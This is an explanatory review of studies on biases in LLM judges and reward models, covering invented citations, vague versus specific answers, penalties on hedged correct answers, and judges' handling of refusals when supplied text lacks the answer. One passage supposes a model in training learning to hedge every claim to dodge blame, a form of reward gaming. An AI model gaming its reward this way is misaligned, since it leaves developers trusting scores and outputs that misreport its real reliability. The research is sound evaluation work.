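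The table gives overall bias sensitivity rates after each kind of training:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B judge | Qwen2.5-7B reward model | Llama-3.1-8B reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary preference data | 20.7% | 33.3% | 31.2% |
| Ordinary data plus OffsetBias | 20.5% | 29.6% | 27.7% |
| Ordinary data plus the new examples | 10.8% | 12.2% | 9.3% |

The comparison with OffsetBias isn't entirely fair, because the researchers used a different training procedure for it. But when they trained the Qwen reward model on the new examples with the loss function they used for OffsetBias, its rate was still only 14.4%, so most of the improvement seems to come from the examples.

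How much of it applies to concreteness is unknown, because Zhou and colleagues report only overall rates for the trained judges. The concreteness examples may also have been weaker than the others. Two people checked a sample of the training data and found that GPT-4o had added the intended details in only 10 of 14 concreteness examples, the lowest success rate among the seven biases they checked.

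The trained judges did better on the rewritten pairs than on the originals. The Qwen judge's accuracy rose from 72.1% on the originals to 77.4% on the rewritten pairs, while the accuracy of the version without the new examples fell from 73.1% to 64.9%. A judge that had learned to ignore the added features might gain a little, since the filter had removed difficult pairs. A judge that had learned to penalize those features would also be expected to gain, because every feature added in its training favored the wrong answer or choice. Such a judge might penalize a correct answer for containing exact figures.

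The training also lowered the Qwen judge's score on JudgeBench, a general test, from 53.4% with ordinary training to 49.7%. When the mix had one new example for every ordinary one, instead of one for every four, the bias rate rose slightly, from 10.8% to 11.9%, and agreement with human preferences on another benchmark, RMB, fell from 60.7% to 53.2%.

### Invented citations on either answer

Researchers can tell whether judges reward or punish a detail by adding it to the better answer as well. They have done this with invented citations, one of the kinds of detail in Park and colleagues' definition of concreteness bias.

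Early evidence suggested that judges trust such citations. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) present CALM, a framework that tests judges for twelve biases. One is authority bias, the tendency to give more credit to statements by authority figures, regardless of the evidence. To test for it, they had a language model invent a book reference, a web address or a quotation from a well-known person, added it to an answer, and had judges compare that answer with another.

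ChatGPT gave the same verdict as before in 66.2% of cases, GPT-4o in 78.7% and Claude 3.5 in 86.5%. Some of the changes were random. When Ye and colleagues repeated unchanged prompts, these judges gave the same verdict in 90.6%, 92.5% and 91.5% of cases. The citations therefore seem to account for roughly 24, 14 and 5 changes per 100. Web addresses had the least effect. In at least one example, a judge praised an answer for its fake citation, but the figures alone don't show which way the verdicts changed.

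Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, repeated the test in October 2026 with five judges from that year and two older ones. They found that most citations in CALM's released data belonged to other questions, apparently because of a mix-up, so they generated new ones. They added three citations to each answer in turn in 150 pairs. The table shows how often each judge chose the better answer.

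| Judge | No citation | Citation on the worse answer | Citation on the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 59% | 47% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 62% | 75% | 48% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 59% | 94% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 71% | 90% | 35% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74% | 87% | 35% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 67% | 89% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 67% | 88% | 31% |

GPT-3.5 still rewards invented citations, but all the newer judges strongly penalize them. GPT-6.1 Sol chose the better answer 94% of the time when the worse one had an invented citation, but only 27% of the time when the better one did. A test that added citations only to the worse answer would have made it look like an excellent judge. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text, and these generally penalize the citations too.

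The newer judges may not be wrong to do this, since an invented source is a fault in an answer. Some of these sources were absurd. One answer, about the last step in a young bird's development, included a supposed 1994 quotation from Nelson Mandela about leaving the nest. Lukassen and colleagues note that only a test with real citations could show whether the judges are biased against sources or just good at spotting fakes. CALM has no test for invented figures or technical terms, so a judge from 2026 that rejects a fake quotation might still accept a fake revenue figure.

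Older findings still shape the general view of these judges. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a study of judges that can use tools, cites work from 2024 and 2025 in which appeals to authority raised scores even when the prompt warned against them. The results for GPT-6.1 Sol and its contemporaries suggest that this no longer holds for many current judges, at least when the authority is obviously invented.

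The evidence on real citations is more mixed. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analyzed 12,249 comparisons between AI-written answers to scientific questions, all with references. They used a regression to estimate how citations affected the choices of human researchers and four open-weight judges, controlling for the answers' length and content. Only the human researchers could consult the cited sources.

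One of their measures is the diversity of an answer's sources, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of citations that go to source i. An answer that cites four sources once each has a diversity of 2. If three of its four citations go to one source and the fourth goes to another, its diversity is 0.81. When the difference in diversity between two answers increased by one standard deviation, the more diverse answer's chance of winning rose by 1.8 percentage points with people and by 5.2 to 7.5 points with the judges.

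The judges gave extra credit for a variety of sources they could not check, but not for more citations. A similar increase in the number of citations lowered an answer's chances by 3.5 points with people and by 12.8 points with Skywork-Critic, a specially trained judge. The effect was small and negative for Llama 3.3 and not significant for the other two judges. Because the researchers did not add or remove citations themselves, other differences between the answers may explain part of the effect.

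### Judges that prefer vague answers

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) reports that judges often prefer an answer with many vague claims to one with a few specific claims, which looks like the opposite of concreteness bias. In the paper's example, the specific answer says that exercise reduces visceral fat, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes. The vague one says that exercise helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health and enhances well-being.

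The researchers tested this on 100 questions, mostly about research on language technology. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to make it vaguer, then rewrote the vague version to make it specific again. Comparing two rewritten answers prevents a judge from favoring one simply because a model has edited it. Three people voted on each pair, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the judge models' choices.

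On average, the four reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. Three prompted judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also chose vague answers more often than people did. Their choices differed most from people's on vagueness and length.

The vagueness test's results rule out the claim that judges always prefer specific answers, but they don't contradict JudgeBiasBench, in which Zhou and colleagues gave one answer more details and the other fewer while trying to keep everything else the same. In the vagueness test, the vague answer usually covers more topics, and a judge may prefer it for that reason. The vagueness test also measures disagreement with people's preferences, while a concreteness test needs an answer that is worse despite its details.

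The same reward models' preferences also differed from people's on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon, where one answer used unnecessary technical terms. This fits concreteness bias well. A reward model can evidently overrate both technical language and broad, shallow coverage, perhaps because each makes an answer look thorough. *BiasScope* likewise lists both preferences for detail and a preference for simple explanations over more accurate detailed ones.

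The reward models may prefer vague answers partly because their training data included OffsetBias, the counter-examples that Park and colleagues had warned could create the opposite bias. This can explain at most part of the preference, because the prompted judges showed it too. When Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained the reward models on pairs in which the vague answer was the worse one, the models' disagreement with people on vagueness fell by 22.8 percentage points.

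## Correct answers marked wrong because they sound unsure

Hedges make it easier than invented figures do to test whether a judge is reacting to wording alone, because adding "I'm not sure, but" to a correct answer shouldn't change what it claims, whereas adding an invented figure does. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* reports such a test, using a benchmark called EMBER. When GPT-4o graded GPT-4's correct answers against a reference, it rejected about 7% of them in their plain form and 26% when they expressed doubt.

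### Three versions of each answer

The larger part of EMBER uses reference-based grading and has 2,000 items from two question sets, Natural Questions and TriviaQA. GPT-4 had answered half of them and Microsoft's Bing chatbot the other half, and people had marked each answer correct or incorrect. GPT-4o then wrote two more versions of every answer, one with a phrase of certainty ("I am confident", "undoubtedly") and one with a phrase of doubt ("I'm not sure", "it is possible"). The researchers told it not to change the meaning and corrected about 2% of the results by hand. The judge sees the question, the reference answer and one version of the answer, and replies only "Yes" or "No".

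The other part uses pairwise grading. It has 823 instructions, each with a right and a wrong answer that GPT-4o wrote. Each answer can be phrased plainly, with certainty or with doubt, which gives nine combinations. The judge sees every pair in both orders, and chance accuracy is 50%.

JudgeBiasBench's bias sensitivity rate counts only correct verdicts that become wrong. EMBER's measure, the verdict switch rate, counts changes in both directions. If x is the percentage of verdicts that go from right to wrong when the phrase appears, and y the percentage that go from wrong to right, then:

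Verdict switch rate = x + y

Change in accuracy = y − x

When GPT-4o judged GPT-4's correct answers with a phrase of doubt, x was 19.4 and y was 0.4. The switch rate was therefore 19.8% and accuracy fell by 19.0 points, so nearly all the changes went against the hedged answer. A high switch rate can also come from changes in both directions. When both answers in a pair contained a phrase of doubt, Llama-3-8B switched 22.1% of its verdicts, but its accuracy changed by only 1.9 points.

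### How much doubt costs

The table gives each judge's accuracy on GPT-4's 844 correct answers, and then on the pairs. All figures are percentages.

| Judge | Plain | With certainty | With doubt | Pairs: both answers plain | Pairs: doubt on the right answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0 | 90.1 | 47.8 | 77.0 | 46.8 |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8 | 94.4 | 91.8 | 88.5 | 72.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 82.6 | 77.9 | 77.4 | 77.3 | 58.0 |
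| GPT-4-turbo | 91.7 | 91.4 | 88.5 | 92.9 | 86.3 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 91.2 | 73.7 | 93.3 | 88.3 |

The GPT-4-turbo row differs from the paper's main results, which show its accuracy rising from 86.5% to 88.5% when doubt is added. The researchers describe it as an exception that prefers answers with such phrases. But the paper's figures for the separate question sets average to 91.7% for plain answers and 88.5% for hedged ones. The columns for correct and incorrect answers appear to be swapped, and the rise from 86.5% to 88.5% belongs to the 156 incorrect answers. GPT-4-turbo is therefore not an exception. When doubt was added, about 31 of its right verdicts became wrong and about 4 wrong ones became right, which gives 19.3 on McNemar's test, far above the 3.84 needed for significance.

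Expressions of doubt also made the judges more likely to reject wrong answers. GPT-4o's accuracy on GPT-4's wrong answers rose from 82.1% to 88.6%, and Llama-3-8B's rose from 46.8% to 87.2%. This is a poor improvement because the judges answered "No" more often to correct answers too.

Hedging can greatly lower a model's measured score. People marked 84.4% of GPT-4's answers correct. With GPT-4o as the judge, the score would be 81.0% for the plain answers and 64.0% for the hedged ones. With Llama-3-8B as the judge, the scores would be 88.5% and 42.3%.

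Phrases of doubt can make a judge reject even correct answers that are easy to grade. GPT-4o accepted 98.4% of GPT-4's correct TriviaQA answers in their plain form, but only 76.7% of the hedged versions. The drop was smaller for the Bing chatbot's correct answers, where GPT-4o's accuracy over both question sets fell from 88.9% to 82.3%. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

The researchers conclude that judges become more robust as they become more capable. The two Llama models fit this, but GPT-4o lost 19.0 points in reference-based grading while Llama-3-70B lost 3.0.

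GPT-4o did much better when grading answers in pairs, losing only 5.0 points. Seeing the wrong answer next to the hedged one may make it easier for a judge to recognize that the hedged answer is right. But Llama-3-70B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4-turbo all lost more in pairs than with a reference. The two parts of EMBER also use different questions, so the format may not be the only reason for these differences.

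### Certainty costs marks too

Adding a phrase of certainty to GPT-4's correct answers lowered every judge's accuracy on them, so the judges were not simply rewarding confidence. The drop was only 0.3 points for GPT-4-turbo and 0.4 for Llama-3-70B, but GPT-3.5 penalized certainty almost as much as doubt.

The pairs lead to the same conclusion. When the right answer was hedged, GPT-4o chose it 88.3% of the time over a plain wrong answer and 90.3% of the time over a wrong answer that claimed certainty. All five judges chose the hedged right answer more often when the wrong answer claimed certainty.

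Clumsy wording may explain part of the penalty. One correct answer in EMBER reads "5 seconds is very confidently the same as 5,000 milliseconds", and a judge could mark it down for bad English.

Another likely reason is that a plain statement already sounds confident, so adding "I am certain" gains little. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Kaitlyn Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed 25 people questions about capital cities with only the opening of a model's reply, such as "I think it's", and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. People chose to rely on the model nearly 90% of the time whether the opening was plain or expressed certainty, but only about 10% of the time when it expressed doubt.

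Some tests of "confidence bias" don't isolate the effect of doubt. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) gives an example about what happens to hair and nails after death. The wrong answer calls their growth "an indisputable fact", while the supposedly hedged right answer states flatly that nothing in particular happens. A judge's choice between them can show how it reacts to boasting, but not to hedging.

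### Phrases that take the answer back

EMBER's most serious weakness is its list of doubt phrases. It uses the 20 most common ones from Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues, who prompted nine models to express their confidence while answering multiple-choice questions. EMBER samples the phrases in proportion to how often those models used them.

Many of these phrases are ordinary hedges, such as "I'm not sure" (12.3% of the total) and "it could be" (4.6%). Others, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer" (10.3%) and "I don't know" (4.4%), sound like refusals, and may often have been refusals in the models' original replies. "Seems unlikely" (6.7%) can contradict the answer, depending on where it appears in the sentence. There is at least some case for rejecting "I don't know, but it's Canberra", because it arguably doesn't commit to an answer.

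These three phrases make up about 21% of the total. GPT-4o went from a right verdict to a wrong one on 19.4% of GPT-4's correct answers. The three phrases could account for all of these reversals, but the paper has no breakdown by phrase to show whether they do. They can't account for all of Llama-3-8B's reversals, which affected 47.3% of its verdicts. Even if Llama-3-8B had reversed its verdict on every answer with one of the three phrases, about 26 in every 100 correct answers would still have been marked wrong because of a milder phrase.

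The wording doesn't force a judge to say "No", either. Llama-3-70B graded answers with the same phrases and lost only 3.0 points.

A second limitation is that the researchers assigned the phrases at random. "I'm not sure" is as likely to appear on an easy question as on a hard one, so the hedge carries no information about the answer. EMBER can therefore test whether a judge ignores irrelevant wording, but not how the judge treats a model that hedges only when its answer is uncertain.

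### A stronger model loses to a weaker one

The researchers also tested whether hedging could change a ranking. Llama-3-70B compared answers from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 to the same instructions and chose GPT-4o's 58.6% of the time. When the researchers added phrases of doubt to GPT-4o's answers only, that figure fell to 22.8%.

Not all of this large reversal is an error. In this test, both answers may be right or both may be wrong. If both are right, a judge can fairly prefer the one without needless doubt, because it is more useful to the reader. The test also hedges every answer from one model, whereas a well-behaved model would hedge only some. Still, a model that hedged a lot would be at a disadvantage in a ranking with this judge, even where its answers were better.

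Asking the judge to reason first, or warning it that such phrases may mislead, only partly corrected the penalties in EMBER.

### Human graders with an answer key

Nine people graded 100 of EMBER's reference-based items. Three saw plain versions of the answers, three saw versions that expressed certainty, and three saw versions that expressed doubt. Their accuracy was 87.3%, 87.3% and 87.0% respectively. Each group gave 300 verdicts, so the difference between plain and doubtful answers is one verdict.

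The sample is too small to rule out a mild penalty. Even if all 300 verdicts in each group were independent, the margin of error on the difference would be about 5 points. Different people also graded each version, so a slightly more generous group could hide a penalty. But GPT-4o's accuracy over all 2,000 items, including both right and wrong answers, fell by about 10 points when doubt was added, and a human penalty that large looks unlikely. The graders agreed less about hedged answers, with an average kappa of 0.68, compared with 0.79 for plain answers (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

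If people can ignore a hedge, something else must explain why LLM judges penalize it. The main suspected cause is the data developers use to teach models what people prefer.

### The trail through preference data

Developers typically train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of responses, then use its scores to train a chat model. If people tend to reject hedged responses, the chat model may learn to avoid hedging and, when used as a judge, to mark down hedged answers.

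Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues looked for the origin of this bias in four preference datasets. Phrases of doubt appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. In direct comparisons, people preferred texts with phrases of doubt 9% less often than plain texts. Phrases of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%), so the order of preference matches EMBER's results.

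The tendency is statistically significant but weak. With equal numbers of chosen and rejected texts, a text that contains a phrase of doubt has about a 53% chance of having been rejected. The comparison also doesn't control for content, so some hedged texts may have been rejected because they were wrong or unhelpful, not because they hedged.

The reward model trained on these datasets had a much stronger preference. The researchers gave it questions about capital cities with only the opening of a reply. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, openings with certainty 0.82 and openings with doubt −1.86. Under the usual formula for training reward models, the probability that people prefer the first of two responses is:

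1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. The gap of 5.89 between plain and doubtful openings gives the plain one a 99.7% chance of winning, although the preference in the data was close to even. The reward model may have exaggerated a weak pattern. But "I think it's" is a strange thing to score without an answer after it, so the result might not apply to complete answers.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took complete responses from RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models, and made two copies of each. One copy ended with a low confidence score (0 to 3) and the other with a high one (7 to 10). Reward models consistently preferred the high-confidence copy, even when the response was bad. The preference was weaker when the researchers removed an instruction asking for a confidence score, so the models were partly responding to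 that request. The experiment tested numerical scores such as "Confidence: 2" rather than phrases like "I'm not sure".

A reward model's preference for confidence can also make a model trained with it overconfident. Leng and colleagues tested this by retraining a reward model to favor high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones. They then trained Llama-3-8B with each version of the reward model, using the same prompts, and compared expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the error was 0.55 with the original reward model and 0.40 with the retrained one. When the models answered directly, without explaining their reasoning, the error was lower with the retrained reward model on all six test sets.

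The link between a chat model's training and its behavior as a judge is less certain. Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues found that models trained on human feedback produced more phrases of certainty than of doubt, while the base models did the opposite, but this finding concerns how the models write, not how they judge. None of these experiments compared the same model as a judge before and after preference training, which would be the direct test.

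EMBER's human graders don't contradict this account, because they were given the correct answer and only judged whether the response matched it. People who supply preference data choose the response they like better, often without an answer key, so they may take a hedge as a sign of error. A model could learn to do the same from their choices and continue even when it has a key.

### Newer tests on reward models and interviews

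The closest replication, *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026), tested five reward models on multiple-choice and short-answer questions. It compared answers that began "The answer is" with the same answers beginning "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". Unlike EMBER's phrases, this hedge can't be mistaken for a refusal.

Before testing the models, the researchers set out how a competent reward model should rank the four possible responses:

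correct and direct ≥ correct and hedged ≥ wrong and hedged ≥ wrong and direct

So they don't object to a small deduction for hedging a correct answer. A judge errs when it deducts so much that a wrong answer scores higher, or when it prefers a wrong answer because it sounds sure.

All five models made the second error, preferring direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. Hedging the correct answer also lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6%. One of the five was the reward model that had scored the unfinished replies about capital cities, so it penalizes doubt in complete answers too. Two others were the 8-billion-parameter Skywork models, which had handled spurious details well in JudgeBiasBench but still penalized hedging.

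The researchers could remove much of the penalty without retraining. A reward model turns each response into a long list of numbers, h, before giving it a score. They averaged these lists for hedged answers and for direct ones, subtracted one average from the other, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction, p, that separates hedged answers from direct ones. They then removed that component from each response:

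h_new = h − (p · h)p

Afterwards, accuracy on hedged correct answers improved. The models preferred direct answers on questions where they had ranked the plain versions correctly, and hedged answers where they had not. This suggests that the models had some useful information about their own reliability, which their general bias against hedges had masked.

Prompted judges have also penalized hedged answers outside question answering. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) used language models to grade answers in job interviews. Every model scored hedged answers lower than confident ones, with averages of 2.61 and 3.28. This is weaker evidence of a fault, because an interviewer may reasonably value confidence and no answer key shows that the two answers deserve the same score.

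EMBER's five judges date from 2024 or earlier. Judges' reactions to invented citations reversed between GPT-3.5 and the models of 2026, so current prompted judges could penalize unsure-sounding answers much more or much less than EMBER's did. The 2026 results on reward models show only that the problem persisted in that kind of judge.

### When a hedge deserves a lower score

A judge without an answer key has some reason to treat hedging as a sign of error. Among the multiple-choice answers that Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues collected, 53% of those with phrases of certainty were correct, compared with 32% of those with phrases of doubt and the 25% expected from random guessing.

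The choice of hedging phrase is less informative than whether a model hedges at all. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, studied 13 models on 11 datasets. They estimated a model's confidence in a statement by asking the same question repeatedly and checking how often the new answers contradicted it. They then ranked each model's phrases by confidence on each dataset and compared the rankings. For Qwen3-32B, the average correlation between rankings was 0.88 when unhedged statements counted as a category, but only 0.27 without them. Whether this model wrote "perhaps" or "it is likely" therefore revealed much less about its confidence than whether it hedged. A judge that deducts more for one phrase than another is probably giving the choice too much weight.

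Ignoring hedges completely has a cost as well, because a model in training could learn to hedge every claim to avoid blame for mistakes. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, includes a deliberate penalty to prevent this:

New reward = old reward × e^(−0.1 × excess hedges)

The excess is the number of hedges above the number allowed without penalty. One excess hedge reduces the reward by about 10%, and five reduce it by about 39%. The list of hedges includes "possibly" and "seems", but also "about" and "approximately", which are often the accurate words to use. The formula counts hedges whether or not the doubt is justified, so above the allowance, "possibly a dog" reduces the reward by the same amount for a blurred shape in the distance as for a dog in plain view.

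## Refusals when the supplied text does not contain the answer

A judge can compare the claims in a hedged answer with a reference, but to grade a refusal it has to decide whether the model should have attempted an answer. This often comes up in retrieval-augmented generation, where a system searches a set of documents and gives the results to a language model along with the user's question. If the search misses the relevant passage, the model should respond that the supplied text doesn't contain the answer. A judge given the same passages can check whether the answer is missing.

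Xu and colleagues at Salesforce AI Research built ContextualJudgeBench to test whether LLM judges prefer a refusal when the supplied text does not contain the answer. The best judges they tested chose the correct refusal in both presentation orders only about half the time, though several almost never preferred a refusal when the text did contain the answer.

### Which answer should win

ContextualJudgeBench has 2,000 pairs of answers, each with a question or instruction and a text. Developers often score such answers separately for faithfulness and relevance, which leaves it unclear who wins when one answer is more faithful and the other more relevant. Xu and colleagues put the criteria in order, and the first one on which the two answers differ decides the pair:

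1. Refusal: if only one answer refuses, it wins when the text lacks the answer and loses when the text contains it.
2. Faithfulness: if both answers are substantive, the one with better support in the text wins.
3. Completeness: if both are equally faithful, the more thorough one wins.
4. Conciseness: if both are equally complete, the one with less unnecessary material wins.

They compared this order with people's choices on 411 pairs of summaries. The summary that people rated higher overall was at least as factual as the other in 94% of pairs, more complete in 89% and more concise in 74%. Models rarely refuse to summarize, so these figures support the order of the last three criteria but provide little evidence for putting refusals first. That choice rests on the argument that the text is the only source the model may use, so a model that answers without support from it is making something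 up.

Two of the benchmark's eight sets concern refusals, each with 250 pairs. In one set, the text contains the answer. The substantive answers come from an existing dataset, and a language model wrote the incorrect refusals. In the other set, the text lacks the answer, and a language model wrote both the correct refusals and the invented answers.

The refusals in both sets came from the same prompt, which instructed the model to name the specific missing information and avoid stock phrases such as "I don't know". In the answerable set, the model therefore had to find fault with a text that was sufficient to answer the question. For example, one question is how to add a line break to a cell in Excel for Mac, and the text gives several key combinations that work. The stated reason for refusing is that the text doesn't discuss different versions of macOS and Excel.

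The prompt for the invented answers asked for step-by-step reasoning and a specific answer, and prohibited saying there wasn't enough information. One question asks how much lower New Hampshire's largest lake sits than Lake Kanasatka. The text describes both lakes but gives no elevations. The invented answer states that the elevations are missing, then assumes "typical elevations" of 504 and 510 feet and concludes that the difference is about 6 feet, so a judge could reject it without reading the text.

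Length and reading difficulty can't explain much of what follows. In the unanswerable set, refusals average 64 tokens (words or parts of words) and invented answers average 63. The texts in that set are also shorter, averaging 418 tokens compared with 1,444 in the answerable set. The judges' instructions also included the rule that a faithful response should refuse if the text doesn't contain enough information.

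### Scores on the two sets

The table shows consistent accuracy, for which chance is 25%, and the total of the two scores.

| Judge | Answerable: substantive answer is right | Unanswerable: refusal is right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 96.0% | 48.4% | 144.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.0% | 52.0% | 144.0 |
| o3-mini | 95.2% | 34.4% | 129.6 |
| SFRJudge-70B (fine-tuned) | 87.6% | 32.4% | 120.0 |
| GPT-4o | 64.0% | 52.0% | 116.0 |
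| Skywork-70B (fine-tuned) | 82.4% | 11.2% | 93.6 |
| Prometheus-7B (fine-tuned) | 12.4% | 44.0% | 56.4 |

With 250 pairs in each set, the margin of error on a score near 50% is about 6 points, so the scores of o1, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o on the unanswerable set are too close to rank.

Neither column means much without the other. Consider four hypothetical judges:

| The judge's habit | Answerable | Unanswerable | Total |
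|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses at random | 25% | 25% | 50 |
| Picks the substantive answer on 90% of pairs and the refusal on 10%, whatever the text contains | 90% | 10% | 100 |
| Notices a missing answer half of the time, and otherwise picks the substantive answer | 100% | 50% | 150 |
| Always checks the text correctly | 100% | 100% | 200 |

On the answerable set alone, the judge that ignores the text looks nearly as good as the one that always checks it.

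The total helps to separate a leaning toward substantive answers from an inability to tell the cases apart. Suppose a judge can't tell whether a text contains the answer. It will then pick the substantive answer in both orders on about the same share of pairs in each set, s, and the refusal in both orders on about the same share, r. Its scores are s on the answerable set and r on the unanswerable one. No pair can count toward both shares, so:

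s + r ≤ 100%

A total clearly above 100 therefore means the judge responded to some difference between the sets. That difference may not be the content of the text, because the substantive answers in the two sets come from different sources and the invented ones may read worse. A total below 100 shows less, because a judge whose verdict changes with the order of the answers loses points on both sets.

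By this measure, o1 and GPT-4o have different faults despite similar scores on unanswerable questions. GPT-4o is only slightly biased toward substantive answers, but it is often wrong or inconsistent on both answerable and unanswerable questions. The o1 model distinguishes the two much better, and nearly all its mistakes favor substantive answers. Its scores are close to those of the third hypothetical judge, which detects a missing answer half of the time.

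Consistent accuracy also makes o1's result look better than it is. When the correct refusal came second, o1 chose it 54.0% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing in a single run. o1 probably did no better when the refusal came first, because Xu and colleagues found that OpenAI's models favor the second answer. If so, o1 preferred the invented answer in both orders on at least 40% of the pairs.

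A judge choosing at random would get 25% of pairs right in both orders, or about 62 of the 250 unanswerable pairs. Skywork-70B got 28. Position bias can't be the main reason, because Skywork-70B picked the substantive answer in both orders on 206 answerable pairs. This suggests that it prefers the invented answers. The small judge Glider-3.8B scored 12.0% and 8.8% on the two sets, and position bias is the likelier explanation for a judge that does badly on both.

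Some judges don't prefer substantive answers. Prometheus-7B did much better when the refusal was right, and so did Llama-3.1-8B, a general model with no judge training (28.0% and 43.2%). Prometheus-7B often favors whichever answer comes first, which helps explain its low total.

Xu and colleagues also tested two specialized tools. RAGAS, which scores the faithfulness of each answer separately, was nearly balanced, at 62.4% and 60.0%. But answer order can't affect its scores, so its chance level is closer to 50% than 25%. MiniCheck, which estimates how well a text supports a statement, scored 93.6% and 20.4%. The 20.4% on refusals may be a side effect of its method. A text about two lakes doesn't include a statement that their elevations are missing, so a tool that looks for supporting passages may find none for a correct refusal.

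### Is this concreteness bias?

Xu and colleagues suggest that the difficulty with correct refusals "may be a special case of concreteness bias", because judges prefer substantive responses. The invented answers contain the kind of detail that Park and colleagues coined the term to describe, such as the elevations of 504 and 510 feet.

But judges could prefer substantive answers without preferring details. The refusals in this benchmark are specific too. The one about the lakes names both of them, mentions what the text says about their location, size and depth, and identifies the elevation data needed to answer. ContextualJudgeBench has no vaguer versions of the invented answers, such as "It sits slightly lower", so it can't show whether the figures made judges prefer those answers or whether judges would have preferred any attempt to a refusal.

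The results for Park and colleagues' own judge also count against a single shared cause. After training on counter-examples, it did well on their pairs for both concreteness and missing attachments, but on ContextualJudgeBench it scored 64.8% when the question was answerable and only 11.2% when it wasn't. If one bias caused all these errors, a judge that had unlearned it should have done better on the unanswerable questions. But the judge may have learned only to recognize pairs like those in its training, and a missing attachment is easier to notice than a missing fact.

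When judges do choose correctly between a refusal and an answer, the choice seems to be made for the right reason. Xu and colleagues used GPT-4o to check, from the explanations of six judges, whether each correct verdict was based on the intended criterion. Correct verdicts on refusals and faithfulness generally were, but those on completeness and conciseness often were not.

### What training a judge does to refusals

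Xu and colleagues' other explanation is that fine-tuning judges causes the problem. They compared three fine-tuned judges, SFRJudge-8B, Selene Mini and SFRJudge-70B, with the general models they were built from. The table adds three more judges built from the same general models.

| Model | Answerable | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no judge training | 28.0% | 43.2% |
| SFRJudge-8B | 70.8% | 22.0% |
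| Selene Mini (8B) | 74.4% | 26.4% |
| Skywork-8B | 60.8% | 12.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, no judge training | 59.6% | 48.0% |
| SFRJudge-70B | 87.6% | 32.4% |
| Self-taught evaluator (70B) | 50.0% | 42.0% |
| Skywork-70B | 82.4% | 11.2% |

All six fine-tuned judges did worse than their starting model on correct refusals, and all but one did much better at rejecting incorrect refusals. Xu and colleagues think the training data contained few or no cases in which a refusal was the better response, so the judges learned that a good response always attempts the task. They inferred this from the scores without inspecting the data.

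The training had mixed effects. SFRJudge-70B gained 28.0 points on one set and lost 15.6 on the other, so its total rose from 107.6 to 120.0. It became somewhat better overall at separating the cases, or at least more consistent, but it also favored substantive answers more. Skywork-70B gained 22.8 points and lost 36.8, a net loss of 14.0.

In *RAGferee*, Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues (2025) tested the explanation more directly by training reward models on data that included correct refusals. They started with search questions and the passages needed to answer them. If they couldn't trace every necessary passage to a full document in a newer collection, they treated the question as unanswerable. The remaining material was often on the right topic, which made the gap harder to notice. Several models then attempted the questions, and DeepSeek-V3 labeled their responses. When the text lacked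 the answer, the training data ranked a refusal above an attempted answer.

The training set had only 4,000 pairs, and about 10% of them had a correct refusal. The table shows how often each reward model scored the substantive answer higher on ContextualJudgeBench. A good model should score it higher almost always in the first column and almost never in the second.

| Reward model | Text contains the answer | Text lacks the answer |
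|---|---|---|
| Skywork-v0.2 (8B) | 92.8% | 92.0% |
| Skywork-v0.2 (27B) | 88.8% | 76.8% |
| InternLM-2 (20B) | 84.4% | 68.8% |
| RAGferee, from Qwen-2.5 (7B) | 92.8% | 33.6% |
| RAGferee, from Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 92.0% | 17.2% |
| RAGferee, from Mistral-Small (24B) | 92.4% | 18.4% |

Whether the text contained the answer made almost no difference for the smaller Skywork model, which was trained on 80,000 general preference pairs. The InternLM model was trained on 2.4 million. A few hundred correct refusals, in a small set built around supplied texts, seem to have helped more than either of these larger sets.

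The refusals may not account for all of the improvement, because the other 90% of the data trained the models to prefer answers supported by the text. When Coman and colleagues trained the same models without showing them the texts, overall accuracy on the benchmark fell from 70–76% to 52–57%. They didn't try keeping the texts and removing the refusals.

Coman and colleagues also found that the improvement didn't carry over to RAG-RewardBench, another benchmark that includes questions on which a model should abstain. There the RAGferee models scored 59–63% and the general reward models 67–74%. Coman and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark. When they removed the supplied texts, the general models lost only about 4 points and the RAGferee models improved, so the right verdicts can't have depended much on the texts. That explanation is reasonable, but it means the evidence for better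 refusal grading comes mostly from ContextualJudgeBench.

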